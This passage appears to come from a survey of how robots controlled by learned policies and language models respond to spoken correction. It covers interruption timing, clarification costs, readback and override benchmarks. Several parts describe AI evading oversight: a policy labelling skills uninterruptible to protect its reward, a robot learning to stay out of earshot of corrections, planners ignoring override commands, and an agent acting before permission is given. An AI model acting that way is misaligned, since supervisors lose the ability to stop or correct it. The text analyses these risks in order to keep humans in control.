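*SwitchVLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) trains the policy itself to handle this case. When a new instruction arrives while the robot is touching an object, the policy learns to play its demonstration backwards, which returns the object to where it was. If the robot isn't touching anything, it moves straight to the usual starting position for the new task. In simulation, SwitchVLA succeeded in 51% of switches made while the robot was handling an object, compared with 8% for π0 and 11% for OpenVLA-OFT. The scoring favours SwitchVLA because it requires the robot to put the first object back properly, which the other two models had not learned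 to do.

### What one sentence can repair

The corrections above redirect the robot, but policies also have trouble with adjustments such as "down a bit". Zhang, Jin and colleagues added comments such as "push right, slightly" to Fast-WAM's instruction while an unknown, constant force pushed the arm off course. Success fell from 42% to 16%. The policy reacted to the extra text but not to its meaning, and moved the same way when the comment was reversed. After they trained it to read such comments through a separate input, success rose to 84%.

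Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) asked in *What Can One Sentence Fix?* which failures a sentence could repair without retraining. They ran OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 on 90 tasks with mostly unfamiliar instructions, and one person sorted the failures into four kinds.

| Kind of failure | Example | Share of failing instructions, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Task misunderstanding | Takes "the middle bowl" to mean the middle of the image | 47% and 50% |
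| Perception failure | Picks up a can when asked for the milk | 25% and 22% |
| Execution misalignment | Reaches the right object but grasps too high | 23% and 22% |
| Multi-step planning | Finishes the first step and abandons the second | 5% and 7% |

Their method could repair only execution misalignment. A person watches a video of the failure and writes one sentence, such as "move down more in 1 to 2 seconds". A language model turns it into a direction, a rough size and a time window, and the system adds a small push $\delta_t$ to the policy's own action $a_t$ during that window:

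$$a_t^{\text{corrected}} = a_t + \delta_t.$$

Apart from these corrections, the policy controls the robot by itself. Repeating failed attempts with corrections turned 65 of 139 failures on familiar tasks into successes, and 33 of 328 on unfamiliar ones. After the team moved the base of a physical arm, the arm succeeded in 10 of 30 attempts to pick up and place a familiar object. With corrections, it succeeded in all 30, and a second set of 30 trials gave the same result. The robot failed in all 30 attempts to fold a shirt and stack boxes, with or without a correction, because it abandoned the task after at most one step, and pushing it in some direction doesn't give it a plan for the remaining steps.

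These corrections were written after the failure, and each took 40 to 80 seconds to write on the physical arm. They worked because the robot made nearly the same mistake every time. Some of the time windows lasted only 0.2 seconds, too short for anyone to hit by speaking live. When the mistake varied, a fixed push could do harm. On one microwave task, it corrected five of nine failures but caused failures in eight of the 41 attempts that had succeeded without it.

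Unlike this method, a live supervisor can name a different bowl. That could help with the two largest kinds of failure, provided the policy acts on the new name once the robot is moving.

### When to interrupt

A robot that can change course still has to decide when to do so. A robot that turns to a new task while it is lowering a plate may drop the plate. Zhang, Nan and colleagues (2026), in *CIRRA*, built a planner for household robots that gives every skill one of three labels:

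- *Immediate*: the robot may break off at any time, for example while walking between tables.
- *Safe point*: the robot continues to the next stable moment. When it puts a block in a drawer, these moments come after it has opened the drawer, after it has put the block in and after it has closed the drawer.
- *Uninterruptible*: the robot finishes the skill first. One example is hanging a roll of tape on a peg.

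The planner can respond to a new request in four ways. It can *fuse* the request into the current plan, as when someone asks a robot in the bedroom to switch off the lamp too. It can *queue* a job in another room for later. It can *clarify* a request like "Bring me my mug" by asking a question. Or it can *preempt* the current plan and put the new request first, as when the bathtub is overflowing. When the planner fuses a request, fixed rules find a point in the plan when the robot will already be in the right place. A language model then checks for conflicts and picks the best position. The rules never delete or reorder existing steps.

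To test the planner, the team wrote CHIRP, a set of 120 household situations described in text. Many come in pairs with almost the same wording, where the right response depends on where the robot is. CIRRA chose the designers' preferred response in 74.2% of cases. The best of the planners that rewrite the whole plan did so in 44.2%, only slightly better than the 39% that queueing every request would have scored. A language model that just picked one of the four responses scored 59.2%. With a larger language model, this simpler method reached 87.5% and CIRRA 91.6%, so much of CIRRA's advantage may disappear as models improve.

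CHIRP mostly contains additional requests, and CIRRA's design suits them. After interrupting a task to handle something urgent, such as an overflowing bathtub, CIRRA's robot goes back and finishes the old task. This is the wrong response to a correction such as "no, not there", which often means that the robot should abandon what it was doing.

In 125 trials with a Unitree G1 humanoid at two tables, CIRRA interrupted the current skill at the correct moment every time, while the best of the other planners averaged 51.6%. But the labels defined the correct moment, and the other planners didn't take them into account. The trials show that a robot can reliably follow such labels while it moves, but they don't test whether the labels were right.

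### Who may call a skill uninterruptible

One of the eight manipulation skills was putting a ball into a can that the robot held in its other hand. Zhang, Nan and colleagues labelled it uninterruptible because letting go would drop the ball or the can. That is a good reason not to start another task, but the robot could still freeze with both hands closed. The same is true of the roll of tape. The label covers both "do something else" and "stop moving", although stopping is usually much safer.

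In CIRRA, even an urgent request has to wait for a skill labeled uninterruptible to finish. If the robot is pressing the tape against someone's fingers instead of the peg, it will keep pressing until the skill ends, even if told to stop. Designers should therefore let the label delay only corrections that redirect the robot. "Stop" should still halt the robot, which should keep holding its load. Rare exceptions to this rule, such as the wheelchair on the railway line, need their own narrow rules.

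The length of the protected period matters too. If a skill has stages lasting $T_1, T_2, \dots$ seconds with a safe point after each, and a correction is equally likely to come at any moment, the average wait is

$$\bar{w} = \frac{\sum_i T_i^2}{2\sum_i T_i}.$$

A 12-second skill without safe points makes the supervisor wait six seconds on average. Dividing the skill into three equal stages reduces the average wait to two seconds. Stages of one, one and ten seconds reduce it only to 4.25 seconds, because most corrections arrive during the ten-second stage. Designers should therefore break up the longest stage first.

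The learned model shouldn't decide which skills are uninterruptible. It may have misjudged the scene, and a model trained with rewards could learn to label a skill uninterruptible whenever an interruption would lower its score. The designer is better placed to set the labels, and can do so by freezing the robot at many random moments in each skill and recording what falls, spills or breaks. Only the intervals in which freezing does more harm than continuing should be protected from interruption, and they will often last a fraction of a second. The model could still be allowed to shorten a protected interval while the robot is working, but never to extend it.

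The supervisor should have a say as well. Someone who uses a wheelchair-mounted robot arm every day may prefer spilled tea to an arm that keeps moving near their eyes, while a designer who thinks mainly about finishing tasks could easily choose the opposite.

### Stop now, or put the paint away first?

Sometimes the robot can leave the choice to the supervisor. Potham and Harms imagine a car-painting agent whose principal tells it to shut down. The agent asks whether it can clean up first, and starts putting the brushes away as it asks. The principal says it can, and Potham and Harms approve of this as a graceful shutdown.

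The agent's question is useful because the principal may not have thought about the paint. But the agent tidies up as it asks, so it is already acting on the answer it prefers. Although this hardly matters with brushes, if the principal had seen a child's hand next to the car, the agent would still be moving when it should have stopped.

A robot supervised by voice should first hold still, with the brush over the tin, and then ask a shorter question. The agent's question is 17 words and takes about six seconds to say, and the robot then has to wait for an answer and process it. "Stopped. Put the paint away?" takes about two seconds, and if no one answers, the worst likely result is that the brush dries out.

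## Unclear or mistaken instructions when seconds count

A supervisor's words may not settle what a robot should do. The robot has time to ask if it is holding still, but may not if it is moving. Suppose an arm is reaching for a cup and the supervisor says "the left one". The phrase may be ambiguous, because the arm faces the supervisor and its left is their right. It may be out of date, because someone moved the cups while the supervisor was speaking. Or it may be clear but wrong, because the supervisor has forgotten which cup holds the tea.

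These problems need different remedies. A robot can clear up an ambiguous phrase by asking "which one?", but a supervisor who has forgotten where the tea is will repeat the mistake. If the cups are moving, they may move again before the supervisor answers.

### Words with several meanings

Whether a phrase is ambiguous usually depends on the scene. "Give me the mug", an example from *Ask-to-Clarify* (2025), is clear with one mug on the table but not with three. "That one" depends on where the speaker is pointing or looking, and a supervisor with little use of their arms may be unable to point. "Careful" might mean that the cup is too full, that the arm is moving too fast or that there is a lamp behind it. Slowing down makes sense in all three cases, so the robot can do that at once and work out the meaning afterwards.

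The robot has no such safe response to "the left one" once the gripper has to close on something, but each further word can narrow the choice. *EarlyCommit* (Khan, 2026) describes a program that decides after every word whether to commit to an object, wait for the next word or ask. It estimates the probability that the speaker means each object on the table and commits when one probability reaches a threshold, such as 90%. In one scene, four objects fit the first three words of "pick up the black block on the right". "Black" leaves three and "block" leaves two, but the robot can't be sure which object is meant until the last word, "right", leaves one.

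With familiar wording, the program committed to the right object 99.8% of the time and saved an average of 0.79 seconds per instruction. With a mixture of unfamiliar synonyms, hesitations and transcription errors, it chose correctly 59% of the time and wrongly 5% of the time. Otherwise, it reached the end of the instruction without choosing and asked for clarification. Raising the confidence threshold from 85% to 95% changed no decisions, because the program was already overconfident whenever it was wrong.

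Some errors don't prompt the robot to ask for clarification because the mistaken instruction still makes sense. For example, if the speech recogniser turns "black" into "back", the instruction describes a different block. Khan simulated such errors in text, without a physical robot or human speakers.

The program also never revises a commitment, so it would mishandle a correction such as "the red one, no, the blue one". Park, Jeong and Gong (2026), in *Premover*, did let a physical arm start moving before the speaker had finished, which cut the average time per task from 60.5 to 49.7 seconds. Acting on a correction before the speaker has finished is safest when the robot only stops the arm.

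### Words that arrive after the scene has changed

The survey *Voice Agents* (2026) points out that objects may have moved by the time a robot acts on "the one on the left". The mismatch grows with the delay. *DrivingBench* (2026) had vision-language models drive a real Toyota Corolla, which kept rolling while they computed. In one run, the car travelled 7.4 metres in the 17 seconds between the last image the model received and the last command it sent.

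A robot can reduce the problem by keeping a record of the recent past. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Vocabulary Spatio-Temporal Scene Graph for Robot Perception and Teleoperation Planning*, built such a record for an operator who watches a distant robot by video and gives it commands in words. The robot stores which objects it saw, where they were and how they moved. It also stamps each image with the time $\tau$ at which the camera took it and the delay $\Delta$ before it reached the operator, who therefore saw that image at

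$$t_{\text{seen}} = \tau + \Delta.$$

When a command arrives, the robot looks up the image that was on the operator's screen when they gave it. In one demonstration, a hand moved from one orange to another and then away. The operator asked for "the orange next to the hand", and the command arrived half a second later. The robot picked up the orange the operator meant.

Wang and colleagues tested four kinds of change after a command: something hid the target, someone moved it, a similar object appeared, or a landmark in the instruction moved. With delays of 0.25 to 5 seconds, the robot chose the right object and located it accurately enough to grasp it in 12 of 17 trials. They give no success rate for a robot without the time stamps, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

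A supervisor in the same room sees the scene without delay but still needs time to speak. The robot should therefore interpret "the left one" using the scene as it was when the supervisor began the sentence, or slightly earlier.

The old scene shows only which object the supervisor meant, so the robot needs the object's current position to reach it. For adjustments, the robot also needs to account for how far it has moved since the supervisor spoke. If someone says "five centimetres to the left" and the gripper moves three centimetres to the left before the robot has processed the words, only two centimetres remain. A robot that adds the full five will overshoot, and the supervisor will have to correct it again.

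### Clear words that are false

People misremember where things are, and a robot that accepts every claim it hears will act on their mistakes. *Knowing When to Yield* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) presents GAVA, a decision rule for such cases. When someone corrects the robot with a factual claim, GAVA estimates the loss from accepting the claim, rejecting it, inspecting the scene or asking the speaker, and picks the response with the smallest estimated loss.

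Let $\pi$ be the probability that the claim is true. A *false acceptance*, acting on a mistaken correction, costs $C_{FA}$. A *false rejection*, refusing a sound one, costs $C_{FR}$. The expected losses from accepting and rejecting are

$$R_{\text{accept}} = (1-\pi)\,C_{FA}, \qquad R_{\text{reject}} = \pi\, C_{FR}.$$

The smaller of these, $R_F$, is the loss from acting on the best guess. Asking has a price $C_{\text{ask}}$ and may not help. If $\gamma$ is the probability of a usable answer and $\eta$ the probability that a usable answer is correct, then

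$$R_{\text{ask}} = C_{\text{ask}} + (1-\gamma)R_F + \gamma(1-\eta)\bigl[\pi C_{FR} + (1-\pi)C_{FA}\bigr].$$

The second term covers answers like "hard to say", after which the robot uses its best guess. The third term covers wrong answers, which the robot follows.

Inspecting has a price $C_{\text{look}}$ and settles the matter with probability $\rho$. Otherwise the robot is left with $r_0$, the smallest of the three losses above:

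$$R_{\text{look}} = C_{\text{look}} + (1-\rho)\,r_0.$$

The robot inspects if $R_{\text{look}}$ is less than $r_0$.

In one example, the robot has to put a saltshaker in a drawer, and someone tells it that the saltshaker is in cabinet 2. The robot has no evidence either way, so $\pi$ is 0.5. Both kinds of error have a loss of 1, so the expected loss is 0.5 whether the robot accepts or rejects the claim. Asking has a loss of 0.25, assuming the answer is always right. Inspecting has a loss of 0.10 and always settles the question, so the robot inspects.

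The robot goes to the cabinet and finds it closed, so it can't yet tell whether the saltshaker is inside. It opens the door and sees a glass bottle and a plate. The simulator always lists everything in an open cabinet, so the missing saltshaker proves the claim false, and the robot rejects it. A real camera could miss a saltshaker behind the plate.

Cheng and colleagues tested GAVA in ALFWorld, a simulator that describes household tasks in text. They chose 162 points early in different tasks and wrote a true and a false claim for each. They worded every claim in a neutral, a doubtful and an authoritative tone, which made 972 corrections in total. GAVA judged all of them correctly, but so did a robot that always inspected, because inspection never fails in this simulator.

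The more informative tests compared total penalties, with 1 for each action, usually 1.75 for a question and 6 for a wrong decision. GAVA reduced the total most clearly when Cheng and colleagues replaced the even odds with an estimate, based on earlier games, of where such objects usually are. The average reduction was 0.42 per scenario. They then fixed every setting and repeated the test at 77 other points, with 308 scenarios, where the reduction was 0.52 (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.71). In those scenarios, GAVA made four wrong decisions, compared with 32 for a robot that simply acted on the same estimate.

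The comparison with a robot that could ask but not inspect was inconclusive. GAVA's average cost was 0.21 lower, but the interval runs from 0.63 lower to 0.22 higher, and the two tied at 63 of the 77 points. Inspecting may therefore add little once a robot can ask someone whose reliability it knows.

No people or physical robots took part. The claims arrived in a standard form, so the robot never had to interpret speech. It finished every task with every method, and a wrong decision only sent it on a detour.

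The estimate of where things usually are can also make the robot reject a correct claim from the supervisor. Suppose that in earlier games a saltshaker was in the cabinet eight times and never on the windowsill. GAVA's formula then gives the windowsill a probability of $(0+1)/(0+8+2)$, or 10%. If the supervisor says that the saltshaker is on the windowsill, rejecting the claim has an expected loss of $0.1 \times 6 = 0.6$, compared with a loss of at least 1 for looking, so the robot rejects the claim without looking. Yet people are most likely to speak up when something isn't in its usual place.

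### What a question costs while the robot is moving

GAVA charges the same price for a question however long the answer takes. The saltshaker can wait, but a moving cup can't. As an illustration, take the costs from the saltshaker example and add 0.1 for every second that the robot keeps moving without knowing whether the correction is true. If the question and its answer take four seconds, asking costs

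$$0.25 + 4 \times 0.1 = 0.65.$$

That is more than the 0.5 the robot expects to lose by acting on its best guess, so it shouldn't ask. More generally, with a delay cost of $d$ per second and a reliable answer, asking is worthwhile only if the answer comes within

$$t < \frac{R_F - C_{\text{ask}}}{d},$$

which is 2.5 seconds here. Inspecting is cheaper and remains worthwhile for up to four seconds, so a glance is often still affordable when a conversation isn't. But no camera can show which cup the supervisor would like.

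If answers are unreliable, they must arrive even sooner for asking to be worthwhile. If the supervisor gives a usable answer 70% of the time and 90% of those answers are correct, the expected loss from asking is 0.47 before any penalty for delay. The answer would then have to arrive within 0.3 seconds, which is too short for anyone even to hear the whole question.

Four seconds is a fair guess for current systems. The language models that controlled a humanoid in *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026) had median response times of 1.3 to 5.9 seconds per command. Asking a question and hearing the answer adds to that time. Better engineering can reduce the delay considerably. *MOMO* (2026) describes a system that adapts a robot's movements to verbal requests. Its developers cut the response time from 15.4 seconds to two or three, mainly by rewriting the software around the language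 model.

Deciding whether to ask for clarification also takes time. *Action Windows Are Inherently Temporal* (2026) tested robots on simulated tasks with time limits. An agent using GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0% in real time, 23.3% when the simulator made computation ten times faster, and 46.1% when computation was a hundred times faster. Human operators scored 85.4% in real time. A designer should therefore do most of the calculation beforehand and give the robot simple rules, such as never to ask for clarification while a full cup is moving toward someone.

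If the robot pauses before asking and holding still does no harm, the delay penalty disappears and the penalty for asking is again 0.25, half that for guessing. Even if the pause does some harm, asking is still better as long as that harm is below 0.25.

Some pauses do much more harm than others. An arm that stops with a kettle tilted keeps pouring, so it has to bring the kettle upright before it asks anything. A robot lifting a pan of smoking oil off the stove has to finish the lift first, because the oil keeps getting hotter over the flame.

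When the robot can't pause or wait, it has to guess and avoid the worse error, as with "let go" earlier. If the supervisor says a cup of tea is "cool enough" and the robot can't tell whether that is true, it should keep the cup away from their mouth.

### Research that puts a price on asking

Many researchers have studied when a robot should ask for help, but most measure the burden of asking by something other than time. In *ESearch-R1*, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated household robot that could ask the user, consult its memory or go and look. Consulting memory carried almost no penalty, travel carried a penalty of 1 per unit of distance, and a question carried a penalty of 0.5, which rose with each further question to represent the user's fatigue. The robot cut its total penalty by about half. But the simulated user answered immediately, so the robot had no opportunity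 to learn that a slow answer can be worthless.

*Ask When It Pays* (2026) bases the penalty for asking a question on how much the answer reveals. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) does factor in time, but to avoid pestering people. Its penalty is highest just after a question and then falls steadily to a minimum. An urgent task instead needs a penalty that rises as the cup gets closer to the wrong place.

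*When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* shows how much the penalty for asking a question should affect a robot's decision to ask. After a failed attempt, the right repair carries a penalty of 1, a wrong one an extra 10, and a question 3. The person answers correctly 80% of the time. Under these conditions, the robot should ask if its own diagnosis is less than 59% likely to be right. If the penalty for a question is 6, that threshold falls to 24%, and at 10 the robot should never ask.

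None of the six vision-language models in the study adjusted its behaviour in this way. Some asked every time, however high the penalty for asking, and Llama asked in only 19% to 29% of cases even when the penalty was low. The models' stated confidence did not predict whether they were right. A fixed rule based on the model's measured accuracy is therefore a safer way to decide when to ask than the model's own judgement.

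How much an answer helped also depended on its wording. When the simulated person named the cause in the same words as the model's list of options, Qwen2.5-VL reached the right diagnosis 79% of the time. When the person used more natural wording, such as "it kept sliding right out of the fingers", the figure dropped to 54%. A question that invites a one-word answer, such as "Slippery?", would avoid some of this loss and save time.

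The clearest treatment of time comes from research on software. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) apply a fixed penalty $w$ to each unfinished task in every period. If the human is available in a given period with probability $a$, an agent waits $1/a$ periods on average for an answer, for an average penalty of $w/a$. They prove that an agent with other useful work can do better by asking sooner, because it can do that work while it waits. An agent with nothing else to do may do better to search for the answer itself first.

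A robot can use the same idea. It can ask "Blue cup?" while unfolding its arm, a movement it needs for either cup, so the question causes no delay. It should also drop the question if it finds the answer by itself. But Wang, Liu and Wang assume that every answer is correct and that each further period of delay does the same amount of harm. In a physical task, the harm from delay can rise suddenly when the gripper closes or the cup tips.

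*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) found that clarifying the goal helps software agents only in about the first 10% of a task, while information about the inputs helps until about halfway. If robots are similar, they should ask which cup the supervisor wants before they ask how far to tilt it.

A robot can also act first and let the supervisor correct it. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that asks a question only when it expects the answer to improve the result enough to justify asking. Language models played the users in its tests. In a household planning task, the assistant satisfied 56% to 59% of the users' preferences, while one trained specially to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many. In a question-answering version where users could easily correct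 a wrong reply, the assistant often concluded that asking first had no advantage. This supports letting a robot reach for the likelier cup without asking, because the supervisor can still say "no, the other one", but it doesn't support letting the robot pour without asking.

### How controllers talk an aircraft down

Air traffic controllers have long guided aircraft by voice. In a precision approach radar (PAR) landing, also known as a talk-down, a controller follows the aircraft on radar and tells a pilot who can't see the runway how to reach it. The American rules are in Order JO 7110.65BB, whose latest changes took effect in July (FAA, 2026).

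These rules deal with ambiguity through fixed phrases. The FAA has controllers give the aircraft's position relative to the course or the *glidepath*, the correct line of descent, so "left" means left of the course. If the radar can no longer measure height, an earlier edition of the FAA's rules requires the controller to say "no glidepath information available" and tell the pilot to abandon the landing unless the runway or its lights are in sight.

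A robot and its supervisor could agree on similar conventions, for example that "left" always means the supervisor's left. But frightened people and visitors may not use these conventions, just as they may not use an unusual stop word.

Controllers and pilots catch misheard words through *readback*, in which the pilot repeats an instruction and the controller checks it. Under Britain's military rules, in *NPA 25 28*, the controller obtains a readback of the altimeter setting before the descent. A wrong setting would distort every height the pilot reads on the way down, and at that stage there is still time to correct it. On the final approach, however, the controller tells the pilot not to acknowledge further messages, according to the FAA's *Section 10. Radar Approaches*, which leaves the radio free for guidance.

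A robot could follow the same pattern by repeating back the object and destination before it picks up a hot drink, then staying quiet during the last few centimetres. If it says "blue cup" as it turns toward the cup, the supervisor can object, and the robot doesn't have to wait for a reply. But readback only shows whether the listener heard correctly. It wouldn't have prevented the collision over Überlingen, where the crew correctly understood a mistaken order from the controller.

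The rules also cover a controller who falls silent. If bad weather is likely, the controller tells the pilot beforehand what to do when no message has arrived for a set time. That time is five seconds on a PAR final approach and 15 seconds on a surveillance approach, where the radar doesn't guide the descent. The pilot then tries another frequency, continues by sight if possible, or switches to an approach that doesn't need radar or to a procedure agreed for this case. If the pilot can't accept that procedure, the controller must ask what they intend to do instead.

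The FAA's *Chapter 5. Radar* has the controller speak about every five seconds on a precision approach radar (PAR) final approach, so the pilot reacts after roughly one missing message. A similar rule could help a robot that can't tell whether silence means a satisfied supervisor or a broken microphone. For a short, risky stretch, the supervisor could keep saying "on, on, on", and the robot would hold still as soon as the words stopped, whether because the microphone died, the connection dropped or the supervisor was choking. The method is tiring, and a supervisor being given a drink can't talk with the cup at their lips, so the last centimetre needs another signal, such as a head movement.

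When an aircraft's heading instruments fail, the pilot can't turn to a particular heading, so the air traffic controller says when to start turning and when to stop. Close to the runway, the pilot turns at half the usual rate. A robot told to move "a bit to the left" could likewise move slowly left until the supervisor says "stop". The supervisor then doesn't have to estimate a distance, and the robot doesn't have to interpret "a bit". At 2 centimetres a second, with one second for the supervisor to react and speak and another 0.21 seconds for the arm to halt, the overshoot is about 2.4 centimetres. The robot also needs a limit on how far it will go if no "stop" arrives.

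### When the person who answers is wrong

Driverless cars already request human help while on the road. In 2026, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey questioned seven companies and found that they still rely on remote workers to get their vehicles through difficult situations. One such exchange is part of a federal investigation into Waymo cars that passed stopped school buses. According to the preliminary account in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus picking up children on the morning of 12 January 2026. The bus had its red lights flashing and both stop arms out.

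The car then sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt. The month before, Waymo had notified regulators of a recall to update the software of 3,067 cars, after earlier incidents with school buses. A software update can change how much the car relies on a remote worker's answer, but it doesn't prevent the worker from giving a wrong one.

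The car had paused where it was safe and then asked, as recommended in the delay example. GAVA would have made the same mistake because, as Cheng and colleagues acknowledge, it follows any usable answer without weighing it against what the robot already believes.

As an illustration, suppose the car was 90% sure that the bus was loading children, and that remote workers answer such questions correctly 98% of the time. By the same reasoning as for "stop" earlier, the probability after hearing "No" is

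$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.02}{0.9 \times 0.02 + 0.1 \times 0.98} \approx 16\%.$$

A one in six chance of driving past children as they board is far too high when the car could wait a little longer. It should stay where it is and ask again, preferably asking someone else, since the same person may repeat the mistake.

The question was also hard to answer well because it asked both whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were on. A "No" could mean either that it was some other vehicle or that its lights were off. "Are the red lights flashing?" would have been about one visible fact, and the car could have checked the answer against its own cameras before it moved.

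## Testing how a robot responds to spoken correction

A test of how a robot responds to spoken correction needs to include both right and wrong instructions, and to check that the robot follows only the right ones. The Waymo car in Austin asked a remote worker for help, got a wrong answer and followed it past the school bus. It would have received full marks on a test that measured only obedience, but using only wrong instructions would give full marks to a car that ignored people altogether.

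### What a test has to vary

A test needs all five kinds of correction: stop, adjust, redirect, forbid and inform.

The timing of a correction matters as much as its wording. The policies in *DeRail* followed a new instruction far less often once the arm was well into its motion. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, people made their first corrections in every phase of the arm's motion, so a tester should choose the moment of correction at random from the whole task and add extra trials around risky steps such as closing the gripper or tilting a jug.

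The test needs to include some mistaken corrections, so that a robot can't score well by obeying every correction or refusing them all. The simplest way to do this is to pair each accurate correction with a mistaken one in the same scene, as in the true and false claims used to test GAVA.

The test should also include "stop", "stop, stop" and "no, wait!" in calm, hoarse and frightened voices, with a fan or television running, as well as speech that isn't meant for the robot. Removing background noise doesn't always help. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PhysiOmniDuplex-Bench*, played recordings to five commercial voice services with and without noise removal. Noise removal reduced transcription errors for three services but made all five worse at identifying the speaker. A robot that takes directions only from its supervisor needs to both transcribe the words and identify the speaker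 correctly.

Finally, obeying should sometimes require the robot to leave its task unfinished. A stop command given one second before the robot puts a cup down is a much better test of whether it defers than one given afterward, when the task is already done.

Five kinds of correction, each either right or wrong, given at four moments, in four sound conditions and at two levels of stakes, make 320 combinations. At 20 trials each, that is 6,400 trials in total. A simulator can run them all, but a tester using a physical robot would have to concentrate on the dangerous combinations and sample the rest.

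### What to measure

| Measure | What to record |
|---|---|
| Stop latency | Time from the end of the stop command to the last movement of any joint |
| Missed stops | Share of stop commands after which the robot is still moving at a set time limit |
| False stops | Halts per hour when nobody has given a stop command |
| False acceptance | Share of mistaken corrections that the robot acts on |
| False rejection | Share of sound corrections that the robot refuses or ignores |
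| Harm while complying | Spills, drops and contact forces between the correction and the end of the response |
| Later avoidance | How much less time the robot spends within earshot after training with frequent corrections |

Test results should include missed stops as well as latency, because a missed stop has no latency to record. If a robot halts within 0.2 seconds 19 times and fails to halt once, its median latency is still at most 0.2 seconds. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) lists an unrecognised stop request and a late one as separate hazards and rates both "High". A late stop can do as much damage as a missed one, so the time limit should come from the task, such as how long a moving cup would take to reach a person's face.

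Testers have to time the response until the arm stops, not just until the software signals that it has accepted the command. Feng and colleagues found a large gap between signalling and responding in conversation. In one configuration, OpenAI's GPT Realtime signalled the start of a reply to 67.7% of requests but delivered timely sound for only 27.8%.

Missed stops and false stops have to be reported together because reducing one tends to increase the other. *The Voice on the Line* (2026) tested filters that keep background sound from interrupting telephone voice agents. Without a filter, the agent was falsely interrupted 2.77 times per minute of its own speech and missed 0.4% of the caller's turns. A filter from NVIDIA reduced false interruptions to 0.95 per minute but raised missed turns to 2.6%. The paper's own filter allowed 1.02 false interruptions per minute and missed 0.6% of turns.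 The two filters would look nearly equal from the interruption figures alone. Steinberg and Gal (2026), in *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots*, found a similar trade-off in robots controlled by language models, where the instructions that reduced false stops also reduced responses to real hazards.

The false acceptance rate should be reported separately for each kind of correction. A robot that obeys every "stop", including needless ones, has a false acceptance rate of 100% for that command, which its designer may well want, but the same rate for "let go" would be alarming.

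To measure the harm a robot does while complying with a correction, the tester needs comparison runs in which nobody speaks. If the robot spills tea in 8% of runs with a correction and 6% without, the corrections account for about two percentage points. The definition of harm also depends on the job. In RoboHD, a simulated kitchen benchmark from *Tripwire* (2026), a run succeeds only if the robot finishes without touching the person. That suits a robot driving around a kitchen, but a robot that wipes someone's face has to touch them, so the tester would measure force instead.

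The easiest measure to overlook is whether the robot avoids being corrected. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* treats shutting down on request and not trying to prevent requests as two separate conditions, and a robot can meet the first while failing the second. For example, it may obey every command it hears but have learned to work where it hears few. To detect this, an engineer can train two copies of the robot on the same tasks, interrupting one often and the other never, and then let both choose their routes without interruption. If the copy that was interrupted spends 60% of its time within earshot and the other spends 90%, the interruptions have probably taught the first to stay away.

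### A benchmark for human override

*EmbodiedGovBench* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) tests both whether a robot finishes its task and whether people can keep control of it. The benchmark covers seven areas, including unauthorised actions, software upgrades and human override. In each of the 25 override episodes, a supervisor interrupts a simulated household robot during a task by telling it to stop, changing the limits on the task or ending a chain of actions.

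The scoring covers how often the robot notices the override, how often it complies, how long it takes, and whether it keeps the state of the task consistent. Qin and colleagues ran four planners. One imitates SayCan, an early system in which a language model proposes actions and a second score measures how feasible each is. Another aims only to finish the task, and a third imitates Code as Policies, in which a language model writes a program for the robot. The last adds a filter that checks permissions and keeps a log.

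| Planner | Noticed override | Complied | Latency score (lower is better) | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SayCan style | 0% | 0% | 0.00 | 100% |
| Task success only | 0% | 0% | 0.00 | 100% |
| Code as Policies style | 56% | 40% | 0.84 | 92% |
| With added filter | 100% | 100% | 0.50 | 52% |

The two planners that ignored every override had the highest task success, which is a strong argument for measuring override as well. The program-writing planner noticed 14 of the 25 overrides and complied with 10, so in at least four episodes it noticed the override but didn't comply.

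The latency column contains a mistake. Planners that never noticed an override have a latency of zero, the best possible score, and perfect scores for consistency. Because the benchmark's accountability score includes one minus the latency, these planners get full marks on that term. Testers should record the latency of a missed override as the full time limit or leave it blank.

Task success is also hard to interpret here, because a robot that correctly obeys "stop" usually leaves its task unfinished. The filtered planner finished only 52% of its tasks, which Qin and colleagues describe as a drawback of conservative behaviour, but this score counts correct stops as failures. It would be more useful if it covered only episodes in which the override left a task to complete.

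The test provides little evidence about speech, because the test program injects the override into the simulation and the planner never has to pick a voice out of the noise. The scoring also treats compliance as correct, as if the supervisor were always right, so false acceptance doesn't appear in the results. Qin and colleagues built the filtered planner to handle the events they test, and the SayCan and Code as Policies planners are simplified imitations of the originals. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown that a high score predicts safer robots in use.

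### Live speech, real people and real hazards

Other tests cover parts of what EmbodiedGovBench lacks. Feng and colleagues, who work at the robot maker AGIBOT, assembled 1,507 sessions of service encounters, many with recorded human speech. Depending on the service tested, it signalled that it had cancelled its own speech after 13.2% to 88.8% of user interruptions. Recorded speech doesn't change in response to the robot, whereas a supervisor whose robot keeps moving will shout, repeat the command or change it. Feng and colleagues plan to measure on physical robots how quickly speech and movement stop after an interruption.

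RoboHD includes a hazard but uses simulated people. It places one in each of 168 kitchen scenes, and in 113 of them the person stands within 0.9 metres of a spot where the robot would normally drive. CHIRP describes its household situations in text. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* warns that a question would be worth less with live speech than its benchmark suggests.

Physical trials with speech have been small and undemanding. Liu and colleagues gave VITA-E, their system for a humanoid robot, 30 spoken emergency stop commands, and it halted every time. It switched tasks on command in 93.3% of trials. VoiceGuard's stop trials used live speech and a physical arm, but they tested only one word, and the participants were lab members.

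None of these tests combines live speech, real supervisors and a real hazard, because testers should not expose volunteers to dangers such as boiling tea. Instead, a dummy with force and temperature sensors can sit where the user would sit, while a real supervisor watches from a safe distance and speaks to the robot.

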